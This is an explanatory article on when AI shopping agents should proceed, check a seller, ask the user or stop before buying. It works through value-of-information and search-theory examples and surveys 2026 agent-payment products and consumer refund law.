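# When AI shopping agents should check, ask or proceed

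## What a shopping agent must decide before it buys

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches, books or buys on a person's behalf. Unlike a price-comparison site or a chatbot that recommends products, it can complete the transaction itself, spending the user's money. The user makes a request in ordinary words, such as "find me a laptop for college under $900". The agent, usually a large language model that controls a web browser or connects to a shop's systems, then carries out as much of the task as its maker and the shops permit.

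Before each purchase, a shopping agent must decide whether it knows enough to buy and whether it may spend the money. To know enough, it must establish that this is the product the user wants, at the price on the page, from a seller who will deliver it. Either condition can easily be met without the other. An agent may have every reason to think it has found the right product but lack permission to pay for it, or have standing permission to spend up to $500 without knowing whether the shop is real.

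Shopping agents still often fail to find a suitable product. In autumn 2026 the card company Visa had 22 personal AI agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips for each agent. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or at least a suitable suggestion, so the share that ended in a suitable purchase was at most 57%. The figure is rough, because the test covered only three products and Visa has its own business in agent payments. Many agents failed because they misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

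### From request to payment

Suppose a user wants a particular model of espresso machine. An established shop sells it for $400, and a shop unfamiliar to the agent sells it for $320.

The agent must first turn the user's request into criteria, including any the user left out, such as the model, a price ceiling or a delivery date. It then searches shops' own pages or product lists that merchants supply to the AI company, compares the offers and picks one. At checkout, the agent fills the basket and enters an address, the shop adds shipping and tax, and the agent pays.

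TechRadar's *I'm a payments expert*, an early account of that final step, describes a fairly crude arrangement in which the user stored full card details with the AI company and the agent typed them into the merchant's checkout form. The merchant was unlikely to know that the customer was software. If the wrong item arrived, the user had to take it up with a shop whose website they had never visited. Newer systems use a payment token, a substitute number that keeps the real card number hidden, but the user is still responsible for returning a wrong item.

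A purchase can go wrong at each stage. If the agent misreads the request, it can buy the wrong thing even when every later step goes perfectly. This is less likely when the user names an espresso machine than when they ask for "a good coffee maker", but the agent may still not know which colour they want or that they need it by Saturday. The product may not match its description. The $320 machine could be refurbished, or an import without a local warranty. The seller may be dishonest and send nothing. TechRadar's columnist, who runs a payments consultancy, expected fraudsters to build sites to trick agents into fake checkouts.

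The terms may also change at checkout, so that $320 becomes $365 with shipping, or a "no returns" rule appears beside the payment button. This may be the hardest failure for an agent to rule out by reading. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate, marked as including a mandatory charge, and gives no information about tax. Even after reading everything available for those dates, the agent cannot tell whether the stay fits the budget. A page like this can be legal. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging to show a total price, but they may leave out government charges until shortly before the customer agrees to pay.

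The problem also affects online stores. The same researchers, who work at the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI, ran an automated assessment of 330 merchants with online stores and could determine the full total at only 18. The scan itself probably explains some of the shortfall, since it found enough evidence to rank only 115 of the merchants, and many shops calculate shipping only once they have an address. Even so, an agent that assumes the price on a product page is the full total will often be wrong.

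### Proceed, check, ask or stop

At any point before payment, the agent has four options. It can proceed on what it already knows. It can check something itself, such as by looking up the seller's record, reading the returns policy, or adding the item to the basket to see the total. It can ask the user. Or it can stop and report back without buying anything.

Proceeding has no immediate downside. Any harm comes later and falls mostly on the user, who has the wrong machine, or no machine, and a dispute to pursue. An honest shop also bears some of it through returns and reversed payments.

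A check takes time and uses computing, which the company that runs the agent initially pays for. A minute's delay can matter a good deal when buying concert tickets, though it hardly matters for an espresso machine. A question takes the user's attention, which is scarcer than computing, and the purchase has to wait for an answer. If the user is in a meeting, the $320 offer may be gone by the time they look at their phone.

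Stopping protects the user's money, but it leaves a user who wanted a coffee machine without one, and they have to do the shopping they had tried to hand over. An agent that stopped whenever anything was uncertain would nearly always stop, because few shops publish a total it can verify.

The process ends only when the agent stops or pays. After a check or a question, the agent must decide again, so the order of checks and questions matters as well as their number. In the resort example, the agent could not determine the total, but the page gave an exact cancellation rule that did not meet the buyer's requirements. The agent could therefore decline the offer without working out the tax or asking the user about it.

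### What the user sees

An agent can ask the user two kinds of question. It asks a clarifying question, such as "Which size?" or "Would you take a refurbished machine?", when the request leaves open what the user wants. It asks for confirmation, such as "Shall I pay $320?", to get the user's approval for a specific purchase before making it. When an agent checks something, it gathers the information itself without involving the user, who may never learn that it did.

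Whether the agent should do more research, ask a clarifying question or seek confirmation depends largely on who has the missing information. Browsing can't establish whether this user minds waiting three weeks for delivery, though past orders may give a hint, so the agent should ask. Whether the $320 shop has a record of delivering its goods is something to research, because the user probably knows no more about it than the agent does and asking would mostly hand the work back. A confirmation gives the agent permission to buy, which neither its research nor a remark about colours can provide.

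A confirmation may also catch a mistake if the user can see it. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes the purchase screen in ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system that OpenAI launched in November 2026. The user reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. A user who sees the wrong colour can refuse, but one who wanted a television for gaming may well approve an unsuitable model, because the screen shows a television at a reasonable price. A clarifying question before the search would have helped that user.

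Likewise, someone who approves a $320 payment to an unknown shop learns nothing about the shop unless the agent reports what its checks found. An agent can therefore ask for confirmation before every purchase and appear careful without having checked anything.

### What agents can buy in late 2026

The product an agent belongs to and the shop it is dealing with determine which of the four moves it can make. Both have changed during 2026, but not always in ways that give agents more autonomy.

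In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. Buyers confirmed their shipping details and paid in the app, while the retailer handled delivery and returns, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Six months later, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 24 March, OpenAI acknowledged that the first version had lacked flexibility and announced that merchants could use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Sales were also weak at Walmart, where an executive said that conversion, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower inside ChatGPT than when the chatbot sent people to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). When the merchant's checkout handles the purchase,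 the assistant recommends products and the user gives final approval by completing the order.

On 13 November, ChatGPT Wallet again changed what shopping agents can do by letting OpenAI's agents pay at merchants' websites. At first, it works only through OpenAI's personal agents, "dots", and only for US subscribers to the Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check, so the agent cannot pay without a confirmation. OpenAI says customers will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, a category of goods or a period. With this kind of advance authorisation, called a mandate, the agent could buy the espresso machine without waiting for its owner to confirm the purchase.

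Google has kept payment inside its own products. *An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026) announced that Universal Cart, which collects items from several retailers and tracks their prices, became available in the US across Search and the Gemini app on 15 October. *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cart also takes payment and that Google plans to bring it to Canada, Australia and the UK next, with no mention of the EU. *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reports that by early November Canadians could buy from lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart and some other merchants within Gemini and Google's AI Mode.

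Retailers disagree about whether to let outside agents in. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, from its store in September, citing security, privacy and transparency, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant altogether (Bishop (2026), *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed the same assistant (Goswami (2026), *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes other companies that fall in between. QVC lets an agent complete a purchase from start to finish. Tapestry accepts sales through Google's AI tools but bars agents from the checkout on its own site. Walmart lets shoppers choose its products inside Gemini, then has its own agent, Sparky, handle the basket. The same article notes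 that Amazon is building its own agent. Security is presumably not the only motive, since a shop that lets someone else's agent do the buying also gives up some of its influence over the customer.

In travel, United Airlines went further than most. Its notice of 11 November, *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), extends the restriction to bookings that reach the airline through travel agencies and aggregators. The notice cites unintended purchases and the unintended use of frequent-flyer miles. It also gives a different kind of reason, which is that a human has to acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no explosives or other banned substances. An agent could not make that acknowledgement on the passenger's behalf, even if it had excellent evidence about what was in the suitcase.

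It is harder to say how common such barriers are. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried the home pages of 555 merchant sites with two automated visitors that openly identified themselves, and neither could read the page at 105 sites (18.9%). The share was 29% among retail sites and 43% among the 35 travel sites. The sites came from client lists published by two payment processors, so they are not a random sample of the web, and an agent working inside the user's ordinary browser may get through where one that identifies itself does not. It is legally unsettled whether such an agent is allowed to do so. In August 2026 a US federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside customers' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's choice not to have the agent identify itself.

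Suppose the established shop, which sells the espresso machine for $400, blocks outside agents, and the unknown shop allows them. The agent can then complete the purchase by itself only at the shop it knows less about. At the established shop, the most it can do is give the user a link.

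## How much a check or a question is worth

Decision theory measures the worth of a check or a question by its value of information, which is the expected value of the best choice after learning the answer minus the expected value of the best choice now. The idea comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract and calculated the most it should pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid.

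For a check with possible results y and possible actions a, the formula is:

Value of information = Σ P(y) × max over a of E[U | a, y] − max over a of E[U | a]

U is how good the outcome is for the user, and E is an average weighted by probability. To get the first term, the agent finds the value of the best action for each result the check might return, then averages those values according to how likely each result is. The second term is the value of the best action without the check. The agent should run the check only if the difference outweighs the drawbacks of running it.

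In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to language-model agents that can question their users. At each turn, the agent subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each candidate question and asks the one with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

Leaving aside the time, effort or money it takes to get, information can't have negative value, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. L. J. Savage and I. J. Good each proved this for a decision maker who updates on facts learned for certain, and Graves extended the proof to uncertain evidence in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. But a check has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. In the resort booking, for example, the tax wasn't worth finding out once the cancellation rule had ruled out the stay.

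### Checking the cheap espresso machine

In the espresso machine example, the machine costs $400 from the established shop and $320 from the unknown one. We assume a 10% chance that the unknown shop is a fraud that will send nothing, and that the user can't get any money back (the next section covers refunds). Compared with buying from the established shop, the user gains $80 if the unknown shop is honest and loses $320 if it is a fraud, because the $320 they paid is gone and they still have to buy a machine for $400.

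Buying now from the unknown shop is therefore worth 0.9 × $80 − 0.1 × $320 = $40. Buying from the established shop is worth zero by definition, so an agent that had to choose immediately should buy from the unknown shop.

Now suppose the agent can run a perfect check. Nine times in ten it learns that the shop is honest, and the user gains $80. Otherwise it buys from the established shop, and the user gains nothing. The average gain is $72, so the check adds $32. This is also the expected loss from buying without the check, which carries a 10% chance of losing $320. *The value of information*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general result that perfect information is worth exactly what the best action available now is expected to lose compared with a choice made in hindsight.

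Real checks make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest shops. Out of 1,000 such shops, 100 are frauds, and the check flags 80 of them along with 45 honest shops. An agent that avoids flagged shops buys from 855 honest shops and 20 fraudulent ones, for an average gain of 0.855 × $80 − 0.02 × $320 = $62. The check adds $22, which is the $25.60 it saves in avoided frauds minus the $3.60 it loses in missed bargains.

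These values depend heavily on how likely fraud was to begin with:

| Chance of fraud | Buying now from the unknown shop | Added by a perfect check | Added by the imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $76 | $3.20 | $0 |
| 5% | $60 | $16 | $9 |
| 10% | $40 | $32 | $22 |
| 20% | $0 | $64 | $48 |
| 40% | −$80 | $48 | $20 |
| 60% | −$160 | $32 | $0 |

A perfect check is worth most, $64, when the probability of fraud is 20%, because the two shops are then equally good choices. Above 20%, the agent would buy from the established shop without a check, so a check can help only by showing that the bargain is genuine. That becomes less likely as the probability of fraud rises, so a very suspicious shop is less worth checking than a moderately suspicious one.

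The last column shows zero where the imperfect check can't change the agent's choice. When only 1% of such shops are frauds, the chance of fraud after a flag is about 14%. That is still below the 20% at which the agent should switch from buying to staying away, so it should buy whatever the result. When 60% are frauds, the chance of fraud is still about 24% after a clean result, so the agent should stay away whatever the result. This check is worth something only when the initial chance of fraud is between about 1.5% and 54%.

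### The same check on a $10 item

Suppose the chance of fraud is still 10% and the check is equally imperfect, but the unknown shop sells a $10 item that costs $12 at the established one. An honest sale gains $2 and a fraud loses $10. Buying at once is worth $0.80 and checking first is worth $1.51, so the check adds $0.71. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, a two-minute wait costs about $0.67, so the check is barely worth waiting two minutes for and not worth three. For the espresso machine, the same check would be worth a wait of more than an hour.

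The agent is equally sure of the seller in both cases, so if it asked or checked only when its confidence was below a fixed threshold, it would treat the two purchases the same way. This is Dong and colleagues' main objection to confidence thresholds, and on these numbers it looks right.

### When a question is worth an interruption

The calculation for questions is much the same, except that asking takes up someone's attention. Horvitz worked it out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment from the text of a message. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar with its guess filled in.

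Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted. The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. Acting is best at high probabilities and doing nothing is best at low ones. Asking is usually a compromise, less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so it is best in the middle. The points where the lines cross give two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and the other between asking and acting.

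Suppose the $320 shop is honest but the machine is refurbished. A user who doesn't mind gains $80. A user who does mind has to return it and ends up, say, $60 worse off. If being asked a question is as bad for the user as losing $2, and they answer accurately, the agent should ask whenever the chance that they would accept a refurbished machine is between 2.5% and about 97%. If the user is in a meeting and the interruption is as bad as losing $20, the range shrinks to between 25% and 67%. If it is worse than losing about $34, asking is never the best option, however unsure the agent is.

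A threshold is fine as long as it changes with the stakes and the user's situation. LookOut let users set their thresholds directly, and Horvitz pointed out that anyone who does so is implicitly assuming how good or bad each outcome would be.

A question is also worth less if the user will be able to correct the agent easily later. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares asking and then acting with acting, being corrected, and acting again. When the researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions and let the user correct a wrong answer, the agent often found no benefit in asking first. But correcting a sentence is easy. For a shopping agent, the nearest equivalent is the confirmation screen, where users can catch only the mistakes they can see.

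### When to stop comparing prices

An agent that finds the machine for $320 could always check one more shop. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, analysed this problem for human shoppers, who face different prices even for identical goods. In February 1959, for example, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for the same Chevrolet. Each extra quote lowers the best price found, on average, but by less than the one before. If half of all sellers ask $2 and half ask $3, a buyer who takes the first quote pays $2.50 on average. A second quote lowers that by 25 cents and a third by only 12.5 cents more. The buyer should keep getting quotes until the expected saving from another one falls to the cost of getting it.

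An agent can do better than fixing the number of quotes in advance by deciding after each quote whether to continue. In *Economics of Information and Job Search*, McCall (1970) derived the rule for someone receiving job offers one at a time. The searcher sets a critical value and takes the first offer that beats it. At that value, the expected gain from waiting for one more offer equals the cost of waiting.

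For the espresso machine, suppose every seller is trustworthy, each new price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $300 and $400, and each look costs $1. If the best price so far is r, the next price beats it with probability (r − 300)/100 and then saves (r − 300)/2 on average, so one more look is worth (r − 300)²/200. Setting this equal to $1 gives r − 300 = √200, or about 14, so the agent should buy at any price below about $314. For example, another look is worth $2 when the best price is $320, so the agent should continue, but only 50 cents when it is $310, so the agent should buy.

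Following this rule, the agent looks at seven shops on average and pays about $307, or $314 including the cost of looking. A fixed plan like Stigler's does best with nine quotes, for an average total of $319. The difference comes from the lucky cases in which the agent can stop early because the third or fourth shop is already cheap enough.

Stigler considered the buyer's time the main cost of a search, and this is the cost that software changes most. If a look costs one cent, the critical price falls to about $301 and the agent visits about 70 shops. The extra searching saves less than $13 in total, and only if nobody is waiting for the result. The saving might also shrink as more people use such agents. Stigler argued that more searching narrows the spread of prices because it leaves expensive sellers with fewer customers.

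Shops differ, so an agent must also decide where to look first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this version of the problem, in which each source has its own range of possible rewards and its own inspection cost. The searcher calculates a critical value for each source separately, using the same method as before. It inspects sources in order of critical value, best first, and stops when it has found something better than the critical value of every source it hasn't inspected.

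The best option to try first can be worth less on its own than the alternative. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop a safe technology, which saves 100 or 55 with equal probability, or a long shot, which saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The safe one is also cheaper and quicker to develop. On its own it is worth 55.5, against 19.7 for the long shot. Yet the best plan is to try the long shot first, because a success makes the safe technology unnecessary, and after a failure the company can still develop the safe one. The advantage is small (56.3 against 55.9 for starting with the safe one), but the same reasoning applies to shopping. A clearance outlet that occasionally sells the machine for $300 can be worth checking first even if its average price is higher than another shop's.

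Weitzman listed many things the model leaves out, including searching several sources at once, which software does easily. The model also doesn't let the searcher accept an option without inspecting it, which a shopping agent can do by buying from the unknown shop without a check.

### Where the numbers can mislead

These calculations need probabilities, and an agent rarely has good ones. It may know roughly how common fraud is among unfamiliar shops, but it didn't pick this shop at random and may well have found it by sorting offers by price. If scam shops undercut honest ones, the cheapest offer is more likely to be a scam than the average offer, and a rule that counts a low price only in an offer's favour will lead the agent towards scams. The agent also can't safely take the probabilities from its own language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns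 to pieces of text often shift with irrelevant features such as typos or length. Later sections cover better ways to estimate the probabilities an agent needs.

Mistaken beliefs about prices matter too. McCall showed that a searcher who is too optimistic about future offers searches too long, while one who is too pessimistic stops too soon. In the espresso example, optimism is the more expensive mistake. If the agent wrongly believes that prices run from $290 to $390, it holds out for $304, looks at 24 shops on average instead of seven, and raises the total cost by $12. If it is $10 too pessimistic, the extra cost is only about $2. An agent that believes prices start at $280 will hold out for $294 and never buy, unless it learns from the prices it sees. Stigler had already pointed out that a buyer entering a wholly new market has no idea how widely prices vary, and so doesn't know how much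 searching is sensible.

A more philosophical objection applies when an agent has only a range of probabilities, such as 5% to 30%, instead of a single one. *Can free evidence be bad* argues that the theorem about free information then fails under the plausible existing theories of how to decide with such beliefs, so the agent may have reason to turn down free evidence.

An imprecise estimate of the chance of fraud often does little harm. If the imperfect check costs $5, running it and following the result beats buying from either shop unchecked whenever the chance of fraud is between 3.5% and just over 50%. An agent that can only place the chance between 5% and 30% should therefore still check. Precision matters when the chance is near 3.5% or 50%, but a wrong choice there costs little.

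Costs and benefits must also be in the same unit. Dollars work reasonably well for an espresso machine, but less well for a birthday present that arrives a day late. Even when everything is money, losing $320 is far more than four times as bad as gaining $80 is good for someone who needs the $320 for rent, and an expected dollar value doesn't account for that. If the agent counts the loss double, buying now from the unknown shop is worth only $8, and the imperfect check adds about $48 instead of $22. The result also depends on whose costs the agent counts. An agent tuned only to its maker's costs, which include the computing but not the fraud, would check too little.

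The calculation also assumes that answers are honest, or that the agent knows how often they aren't. But scammers have good reason to learn what agents check. Suppose fraudulent shops adapt until the check catches only 20% of them, while still flagging 5% of honest shops. The check's value drops from $22 to $2.80, but an agent relying on the old figures will still pay up to $22 for it. It will also trust a clean result too much. Users are less likely to deceive their own agent, but they may not know what they want until they see it. Research systems tend to avoid this problem. Dong and colleagues, for example, have a language model predict the user's replies and restrict the agent to closed questions, such as yes-or-no or multiple choice, so the calculation doesn't account for a reply like "it depends on how loud it is."

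### Looking only one step ahead

The calculations so far assume that the agent acts after one check or one question. This shortcut is common, but it can fail badly. Suppose the chance of fraud is 40%, so the agent would currently go to the established shop. The agent can run two checks, perhaps one on the company's registration and one on its street address. Every honest shop passes both, and each check catches half of the frauds, independently of the other.

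If the shop passes one check, the chance of fraud falls from 40% to 25%. That is still above 20%, so the agent still goes to the established shop. It does the same if the shop fails, so either check alone is worth nothing. But if the shop passes both, the chance of fraud is about 14%, and the agent should buy from it. Together the checks are worth 0.6 × $80 − 0.1 × $320 = $16. If they cost $2 each, an agent that looks only one step ahead will run neither and miss an expected net gain of more than $12.

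Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that this kind of error can only make an agent stop too early. Whenever a one-step calculation favours gathering more evidence, the best possible policy does too, but the best policy may also continue when the calculation favours stopping, because changing one's mind often takes more than one piece of evidence. An agent can therefore trust a one-step "check" more than a one-step "stop". A simple remedy is to estimate the value of sensible pairs or bundles of checks as well as single ones.

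Price comparison largely avoids the problem. Weitzman found that ranking sources by their critical values is optimal, even though each value depends only on the gain from opening that source and then stopping. This works because opening a source reveals everything about it and nothing about the others. Checks on a single seller are different because they all bear on the same uncertain fact.

A one-step calculation also leaves out the option of asking later. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much that matters by removing a piece of information from a task and supplying it partway through. On a set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 if the agent never got the missing information, 0.78 if it got it a tenth of the way through, and 0.50 at 30%. By 70%, the information no longer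 helped. Missing input data, such as an unspecified source, stayed useful until about halfway. When it was supplied at 90%, agents did worse than if they had never received it (0.25 against 0.33).

None of these were shopping tasks, some of the groups were very small, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Still, the pattern makes sense for a shopping agent. Asking whether the user wants a built-in grinder is worth much more before the agent has compared 40 coffee machines without one. A question about the delivery address can wait until checkout.

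### The cost of deliberating

Working out whether to check takes time and computing too. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in work published around 1990, treated whether to compute further as a decision in its own right. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value: the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and then continuing as well as possible, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no further computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

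Taken literally, this leads to a regress, since deciding what to think about also takes thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best possible sequence of computations is intractable, but that some reasoning about when to think can still beat both extremes. A program for the board game Othello supports this. Russell and Wefald built it on the one-step assumption, even though they showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the assumption doesn't hold in general. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions in the same way, while examining far fewer of them.

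Hay and colleagues showed that a sensible agent can spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. In one of their examples, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. To learn which, it can run trials that each use few resources. A success followed by a failure leaves it as unsure as before, with the same reason to run another trial. This can go on for any length of time, although longer runs are less likely. What the agent has already spent doesn't affect whether the next trial is worthwhile, because the agent can't recover it.

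However, Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of steps under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Perfect information is worth $32 for the espresso machine with a 10% chance of fraud, so if each check costs $1, the best policy uses at most 32 checks on average.

The value of perfect information is also quick to calculate, so the agent can do that first. It multiplies the chance that its current choice is wrong by what the user would lose if it were. For the $10 item, that is 10% of $10, or $1. No check on the seller, or sequence of checks, can be worth more than that. If even the cheapest check costs more than $1, the agent can buy the item without calculating anything else.

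## What a wrong purchase costs and whether it can be undone

In the calculations above, a user who sent $320 to a fraudulent shop lost all of it, but one who received an unwanted refurbished machine from an honest shop was only $60 worse off. The two purchases differ in reversibility, which is how fully the user can undo a purchase and what that costs.

Some purchases can be only partly undone. The honest shop refunds the $320, but the user might pay $25 for return postage, spend an hour packing the machine and queuing at the post office ($20 at $20 an hour), and wait two more weeks for a replacement, which they would have paid $15 to avoid. These add up to the $60. If the machine was a birthday present, a refund can't undo missing the birthday. The user also can't take back the name and address they gave the shop, although a bank can replace their card number.

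A returns policy doesn't protect the user from a scam shop, which can advertise 60 days of free returns as easily as any other shop. A user who has been defrauded has to recover the money through their bank or card company. Suppose they paid by credit card, the card company refunds four in five such payments, and each dispute takes an hour. A fraud then costs $84 on average ($64 in unrecovered money and $20 in time) instead of $320. If the chance of fraud is still 10%, buying from the unknown shop without a check is worth about $64 instead of $40, and the imperfect check adds only about $3 instead of $22. A check that is well worth running before a bank transfer may therefore be hardly worth running before a card payment.

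### Booking a flight the user may not have meant

A user asks for "the Friday evening flight to Chicago", and there are two. The agent is 80% sure that they mean the earlier one. If booking the wrong flight costs $150, a question that settles which flight they mean removes a 20% chance of losing $150, so it is worth up to $30. Answering takes a minute of the user's time, worth about $0.33, so the agent should ask.

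If the user can instead cancel for free and correct the booking in two minutes, a mistake costs about $0.67. The question is then worth 20% of that, about $0.13, which is less than the cost of answering it. The agent should book the earlier flight and tell the user, even though it is no more certain than before.

But this assumes that the user notices a mistake before the free cancellation ends. If they don't, the mistake costs the full $150. The average cost of a mistake is therefore the chance of noticing it times $0.67, plus the chance of missing it times $150:

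| Mistakes the user misses | Average cost of a mistake | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.67 | $0.13 |
| 1 in 150 | $1.66 | $0.33 |
| 1 in 50 | $3.65 | $0.73 |
| 1 in 10 | $15.60 | $3.12 |
| All | $150 | $30 |

The agent should still ask if the user would miss more than about one in 150 of its mistakes, and most people probably would. Someone who handed over a booking to save time may only glance at the confirmation email, and an 8:40 departure looks as plausible as a 6:10 one. The users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test could always correct a wrong answer, but a traveller can only do so before a deadline.

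Free cancellation also refunds the fare but doesn't hold the price of the right flight. If the later flight has a one-in-four chance of going up by $40 before the user switches, a mistake costs $10 more on average. Asking the user is then worth about $2.13, even if the user notices every mistake.

An agent can make mistakes easier to notice by naming the option it didn't choose: "I booked the 6:10, not the 8:40. You can cancel free until noon tomorrow." If nobody replies, the agent has to decide whether to keep the ticket. Keeping it past the deadline has an expected loss of $30, so cancelling is better only if the agent expects a new booking to cost less than $30 extra.

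### What the law lets a buyer undo

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011), known as the Consumer Rights Directive, lets EU consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts on delivery. The seller must refund the price and the cost of its cheapest standard delivery within 14 days of hearing that the buyer is withdrawing, though it can wait until it has the goods or proof that the buyer sent them. The buyer normally pays the return postage. The buyer also pays for any loss in value from handling the goods more than was needed to see what they are like and whether they work, so using a coffee machine for a week could reduce the refund.

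A buyer needs no reason to cancel during a cooling-off period, so it shouldn't matter whether they or their agent made the mistake. But *Digital commerce redefined*, by the law firm Linklaters, lists how cooling-off periods apply to agents' purchases as an unsettled question.

Withdrawing has also become easier. Since 19 June 2026, online shops have had to let consumers withdraw on the website or app where they bought, and to send a confirmation showing when they did so, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. The confirmation helps because the directive requires consumers to prove that they withdrew. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* points out that the new function doesn't extend the right to purchases it didn't already cover.

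The exceptions to the European right of withdrawal cover many of the things people might ask an agent to book. Buyers have no right to withdraw from a hotel stay, car rental, catering or leisure activity booked for a specific date. Passenger transport, including flights, is outside the withdrawal rules. Among goods, the exceptions include personalised items, food that spoils quickly, and sealed hygiene products that the buyer has opened. A European user can therefore return the wrong espresso machine, but if an agent books the wrong dates at a resort, the user depends on the resort's cancellation terms.

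Two smaller provisions of the directive could also help a shopping agent's user. If a shop adds an extra, such as insurance, through a pre-ticked box and the agent fails to untick it, the user can claim the money back. And if the agent tells the seller before buying that delivery by Saturday is essential, which takes little effort, the user can end the contract immediately if the order doesn't arrive by then. Otherwise, the user generally has to give a late seller more time first.

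The US has no general federal right to return online purchases, so whether a buyer can return something usually depends on the shop's policy. But it does have a rule for flights that the EU lacks. As of July 2026, the *Customer Service Plan* section of the Code of Federal Regulations covers reservations made a week or more before departure. It requires airlines either to hold the reservation at the quoted fare without payment for at least 24 hours, or to let the customer cancel it without penalty for at least that long. An airline that offers free holds therefore doesn't have to offer free cancellation after payment.

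In the flight example, if departure is eight days away, the agent may be able to book the likelier flight without asking, but if it is six days away and the fare is non-refundable, the question could be worth $30. The Vacationer, a travel site, notes that the federal rule covers only flights booked directly with airlines. If an airline's website blocks the agent and it books through an online travel agency instead, it may lose the option to cancel for free.

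Some airlines go further than the rule requires. According to Daily Passport, American Airlines gives full refunds on tickets booked as little as two days before departure, and many European airlines voluntarily offer 24-hour cancellation. An agent therefore has to read the airline's own terms, which may still be unclear. On the website of one airline that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined, one page allowed cancellation without penalty within 24 hours, but another excluded part of the fare from refunds, so the agent couldn't tell how much its user would get back.

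### Getting money back through a card or bank

A payment dispute can help when the seller won't. How much it helps depends on the payment method, which matters more when an agent made the payment.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, sets out the American rules. For electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, the law presumes that the consumer authorised a payment if they gave an agent the credentials to make it, even if the agent did something they didn't intend. A credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the user's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe that the agent could act for the user. According to Goodwin, this is arguably broad enough to cover an agent that exceeded its instructions.

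Credit card users can also dispute a purchase because they didn't accept the goods or because the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. A user whose espresso machine never arrives can dispute the purchase without arguing about what the agent had permission to do. If the right machine arrives in a colour the agent chose but the user dislikes, a dispute over delivery won't help, because the seller delivered what it agreed to.

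In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company share responsibility with the seller for credit card purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. But in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Downes says it is not yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback, the card networks' own refund process, would apply to purchases made within an AI platform. An agent shouldn't assume that paying by card there gives the same protection as paying by card at a shop's checkout.

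### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Suppose a user sets a limit of $350 and the agent spends $400 on the espresso machine. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a person told to spend up to $100 on an overnight delivery who spends $150. Traditionally, that person owes the $50 difference if the extra spending was beyond their authority. By the same reasoning, the shopping agent would owe its user $50, but software has no money of its own and the law doesn't hold it liable.

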